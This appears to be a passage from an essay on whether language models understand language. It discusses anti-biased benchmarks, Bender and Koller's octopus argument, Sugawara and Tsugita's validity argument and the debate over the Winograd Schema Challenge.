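2. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such concepts into facts and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with the board.
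3. It has principled understanding if it replaces many memorised facts with a rule that generates them. The network that learned modular addition did this by treating numbers as rotations around a circle.

Any of these can coexist with cruder methods in one model. Othello-GPT relied less on its internal representation of the board in the last moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then. Researchers studying syllogisms found a mechanism that followed the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the content often overrode it. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel, and conclude that even broad success on tests can't show whether a general principle or many crude rules produced it.

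On the process view, premise (4) is easy to accept, because the intended reasoning is a good example of the right process. Whether the argument succeeds then depends on premise (3). Robust accuracy alone can't establish understanding in this sense, but it can when combined with experiments in which researchers alter the process and predict how the answers will change.

### Understanding in degrees

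If one model can contain both principles and crude rules, asking whether it understands may be the wrong question. Beckmann and Queloz prefer to ask which mechanisms handle a given task and what level of understanding they reach. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who deleted the nouns from benchmark texts, also treat understanding as a matter of degree.

This changes what an anti-biased test can measure. Suppose a model uses the intended reasoning on a share *u* of the items and is always right there. On the rest it uses a shortcut that is right with probability *s*. Its score is

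*u* + (1 − *u*)*s*.

On a standard test, where *s* might be 0.9, a model that reasons on half of the items would score 95%, and one that reasons on 90% of them would score 99%. On an anti-biased test, where the shortcut always fails and *s* is 0, the same two models would score 50% and 90%. The standard test barely distinguishes them. The anti-biased score equals *u*, the share of items on which the model reasons, so no pass mark is necessary.

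The estimate assumes that the model reasons equally often on both tests, has no other shortcut, and uses one method per item. If several mechanisms contribute to every answer, *u* is at best a rough summary of how often the better ones determine the answer. *u* also measures only how often the model uses the intended reasoning, so a model could reason on every item about containers and still not understand what gratitude is.

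### A link to intentions and the world

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no amount of text prediction can produce understanding. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a pose with one hand inside the coat. Intents are usually about something outside language, so a system trained only on text has access to the expressions but not the intents.

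They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a catapult made from coconuts and asks for suggestions. The octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it notices that B used to answer similar messages with praise, so it does the same. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus must fail here. They sent a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language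 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The octopus story contains two separate claims. One is that a system trained only on text lacks meaning by definition, which no test result could refute. The other is a prediction that such a system will eventually respond in a way that exposes this lack. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, dispute the prediction. Following Sahlgren and Carlsson, they point out that the web contains plenty of advice about bears, so a model could learn to give a useful answer. They add that even people might fail the octopus test, and that a system that failed it might still understand the language.

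Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that the octopus would succeed given enough text. They answer that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. That would be true of Block's machine, but their answer assumes that a learner must either grasp meaning or memorise. Othello-GPT shows a third possibility, because it learned only from lists of moves and formed a record of the board that it could apply to games it had never seen. That record is not connected to a physical board, so Bender and Koller could still deny that the model knows what the moves mean. But the result shows that a learner can recover some of the structure behind a text from the text alone.

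Their treatment of machine translation shows how hard the claim about meaning is to test. If a system trained on unpaired texts in two languages translated as well as one trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

The argument also covers fewer models than people often assume. Bender and Koller apply it only to systems trained purely to predict text. They exempt systems trained on reading tests, because a label such as "entailment" gives the system some information about how the sentences are related. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI is therefore outside the argument, and they cite its failures on HANS only as a warning against trusting scores. They also grant that a model could learn part of what computer code means from unit tests, which specify what a program should return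 for a given input. Developers now train large models on images, people's ratings of answers and the results of running code, so few current models have learned from text prediction alone. The dispute continues even so, and *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) offers materials for teaching it to undergraduates.

On this view of understanding, premise (4) fails. NLI tests whether a system can relate one sentence to another, and a system might do this perfectly without connecting either sentence to anything else. Bender and Koller say that one could describe a successful NLI system as finding entailments reliably without understanding the text. Robustness to dataset bias can't settle whether the system understands the text, since it only shows that the system relates the sentences properly. More relevant evidence would come from tests that involve something besides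 text, such as asking how many dogs in a photograph are jumping.

### What an observer may infer

Sugawara and Tsugita treat language understanding as a property that depends on how people respond, without saying what understanding itself is. A simple theory of colour, for example, holds that a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Similarly, on their account, a system understands language under a condition *c* if and only if an average observer, given the system's performance on a test under *c*, assigns a probability above some threshold to the hypothesis that it does. The condition specifies the task, the skills and the kind of text.

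Sugawara and Tsugita intend this as a scheme that a test's users complete by deciding what "understands" means for their purpose. Someone who wants to sort customer complaints can define the word differently from someone who wants to know what a contract implies, and so need different evidence. The scheme would be circular as a definition, because the observer's hypothesis contains the word "understands".

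This scheme has the odd consequence that two observers can reach opposite verdicts about the same model. Using the invented numbers from the start of this discussion, an observer who considers only the known shortcut gives understanding a probability of 94% after the model passes. Another, who allows a one in ten chance of an unforeseen shortcut, gives it 87%. If the threshold is 90%, only the first concludes that the model understands. Block objected to judges on these grounds, because whether a machine thinks should not depend on how gullible people are.

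Sugawara and Tsugita's best protection against this is the validity argument, which they borrow from educational testing. It breaks the path from a test to a decision into six steps and requires evidence for each. The table uses their example, SQuAD, the reading test to which Jia and Liang added distractor sentences.

| Step | What the evidence must show | The case of SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Domain definition | The questions call for the skills of interest. | Its makers labelled the reasoning in 100 questions, but reasoning about time and causes may be missing. |
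| Evaluation | The scoring reflects those skills. | Scores based on matching words can't show which skill a model lacks. |
| Generalisation | The score is reliable and would recur on similar questions. | Scores fell considerably on newspaper articles and product reviews. |
| Explanation | The skills account for the score. | Distractor sentences misled the models. |
| Extrapolation | Success carries over to related tasks. | A good model should also do well on other question-answering tests. |
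| Utilisation | The score supports the intended use. | SQuAD itself does not check for social biases or resistance to attacks. |

Anti-biased tests mainly provide evidence about the explanation step. A model could pass all of them and still do badly on other kinds of text or be useless for the intended task. On this view, robustness to dataset bias is therefore one part of the case for understanding, and how much more evidence is needed depends on the purpose.

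People using this method can still disagree, because someone has to judge when the evidence for a step is sufficient, but they have to say which step they doubt. That helps with the Winograd challenge, whose designers had two different complaints.

### Whether the standard moved

One complaint was that the schemas cover too little of common sense. They hardly touch on crafts, farming or ethics, and only one deals with what people know about other people's beliefs, so success on them could never have shown common sense in general, whatever method a program used. People pointed out this flaw in the test long before any model passed, so they can't be accused of changing the standard after the result. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that pronouns were just one type of example among thousands, and that the challenge would encourage clever tricks for solving it without understanding.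 At a conference in 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether a pass alone would convince them that a system was intelligent.

The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge did change their view of what passing it shows. Levesque had argued that the test would be hard to game, and the designers had expected a program that solved it to have a reasonable amount of common sense. Kocijan and colleagues openly call that expectation a mistake. Their reason for rejecting it would have been just as good in 2011, so the change was a correction rather than an excuse.

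The other complaint was that models resolve the pronouns without using common sense. This is harder to defend. Kocijan and colleagues cite Elazar and colleagues, who attributed the high scores to lenient scoring, leftover cues and knowledge absorbed from huge training sets. When they corrected for these, performance dropped significantly, which is evidence that the scores had been inflated. But they studied fine-tuned models, so their analysis doesn't explain GPT-3's 88.3%. Their third explanation, absorbed knowledge, is also open to question. Someone who has learned from reading that large things don't fit into small ones has learned a piece of common sense, and it is not obvious why this should count against a model, unless its training data included the test sentences.

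Kocijan and colleagues also point to other mistakes by AI systems of the time, from nonsensical answers to garbled speech transcripts. They argue that if models lack common sense but can resolve pronouns, then resolving pronouns doesn't require common sense. But a model might use everyday knowledge about containers well and other everyday knowledge badly. Its other failures show that its common sense is unreliable, not that it used none to resolve the pronoun in the trophy sentence. Some of the failures also came from different programs than the ones that resolved the pronouns.

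Someone who dismisses a success should give a reason that others can check, just as someone who excuses a failure should name the obstacle. Researchers can check "it used word associations" by removing the associated words, and "it can't use this knowledge in other tasks" by setting other tasks. "It passed, but it doesn't really understand" gives them nothing to check, unless the speaker means, as Bender and Koller do, that understanding requires something no text test could measure.

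Kocijan and colleagues now doubt that any collection of short questions of one type can test common sense adequately. They suggest having systems answer open questions about long documents, carry out new tasks from spoken or written instructions, or respond to an examiner who can follow up on suspicious answers. All of these are harder to mark than a choice between two nouns. The test's designers did not require explanations because those are also hard to mark, although researchers suggested requiring them as early as 2013. Kocijan and colleagues report that models that choose the right noun have often been unable to pick the right explanation for it from a list.
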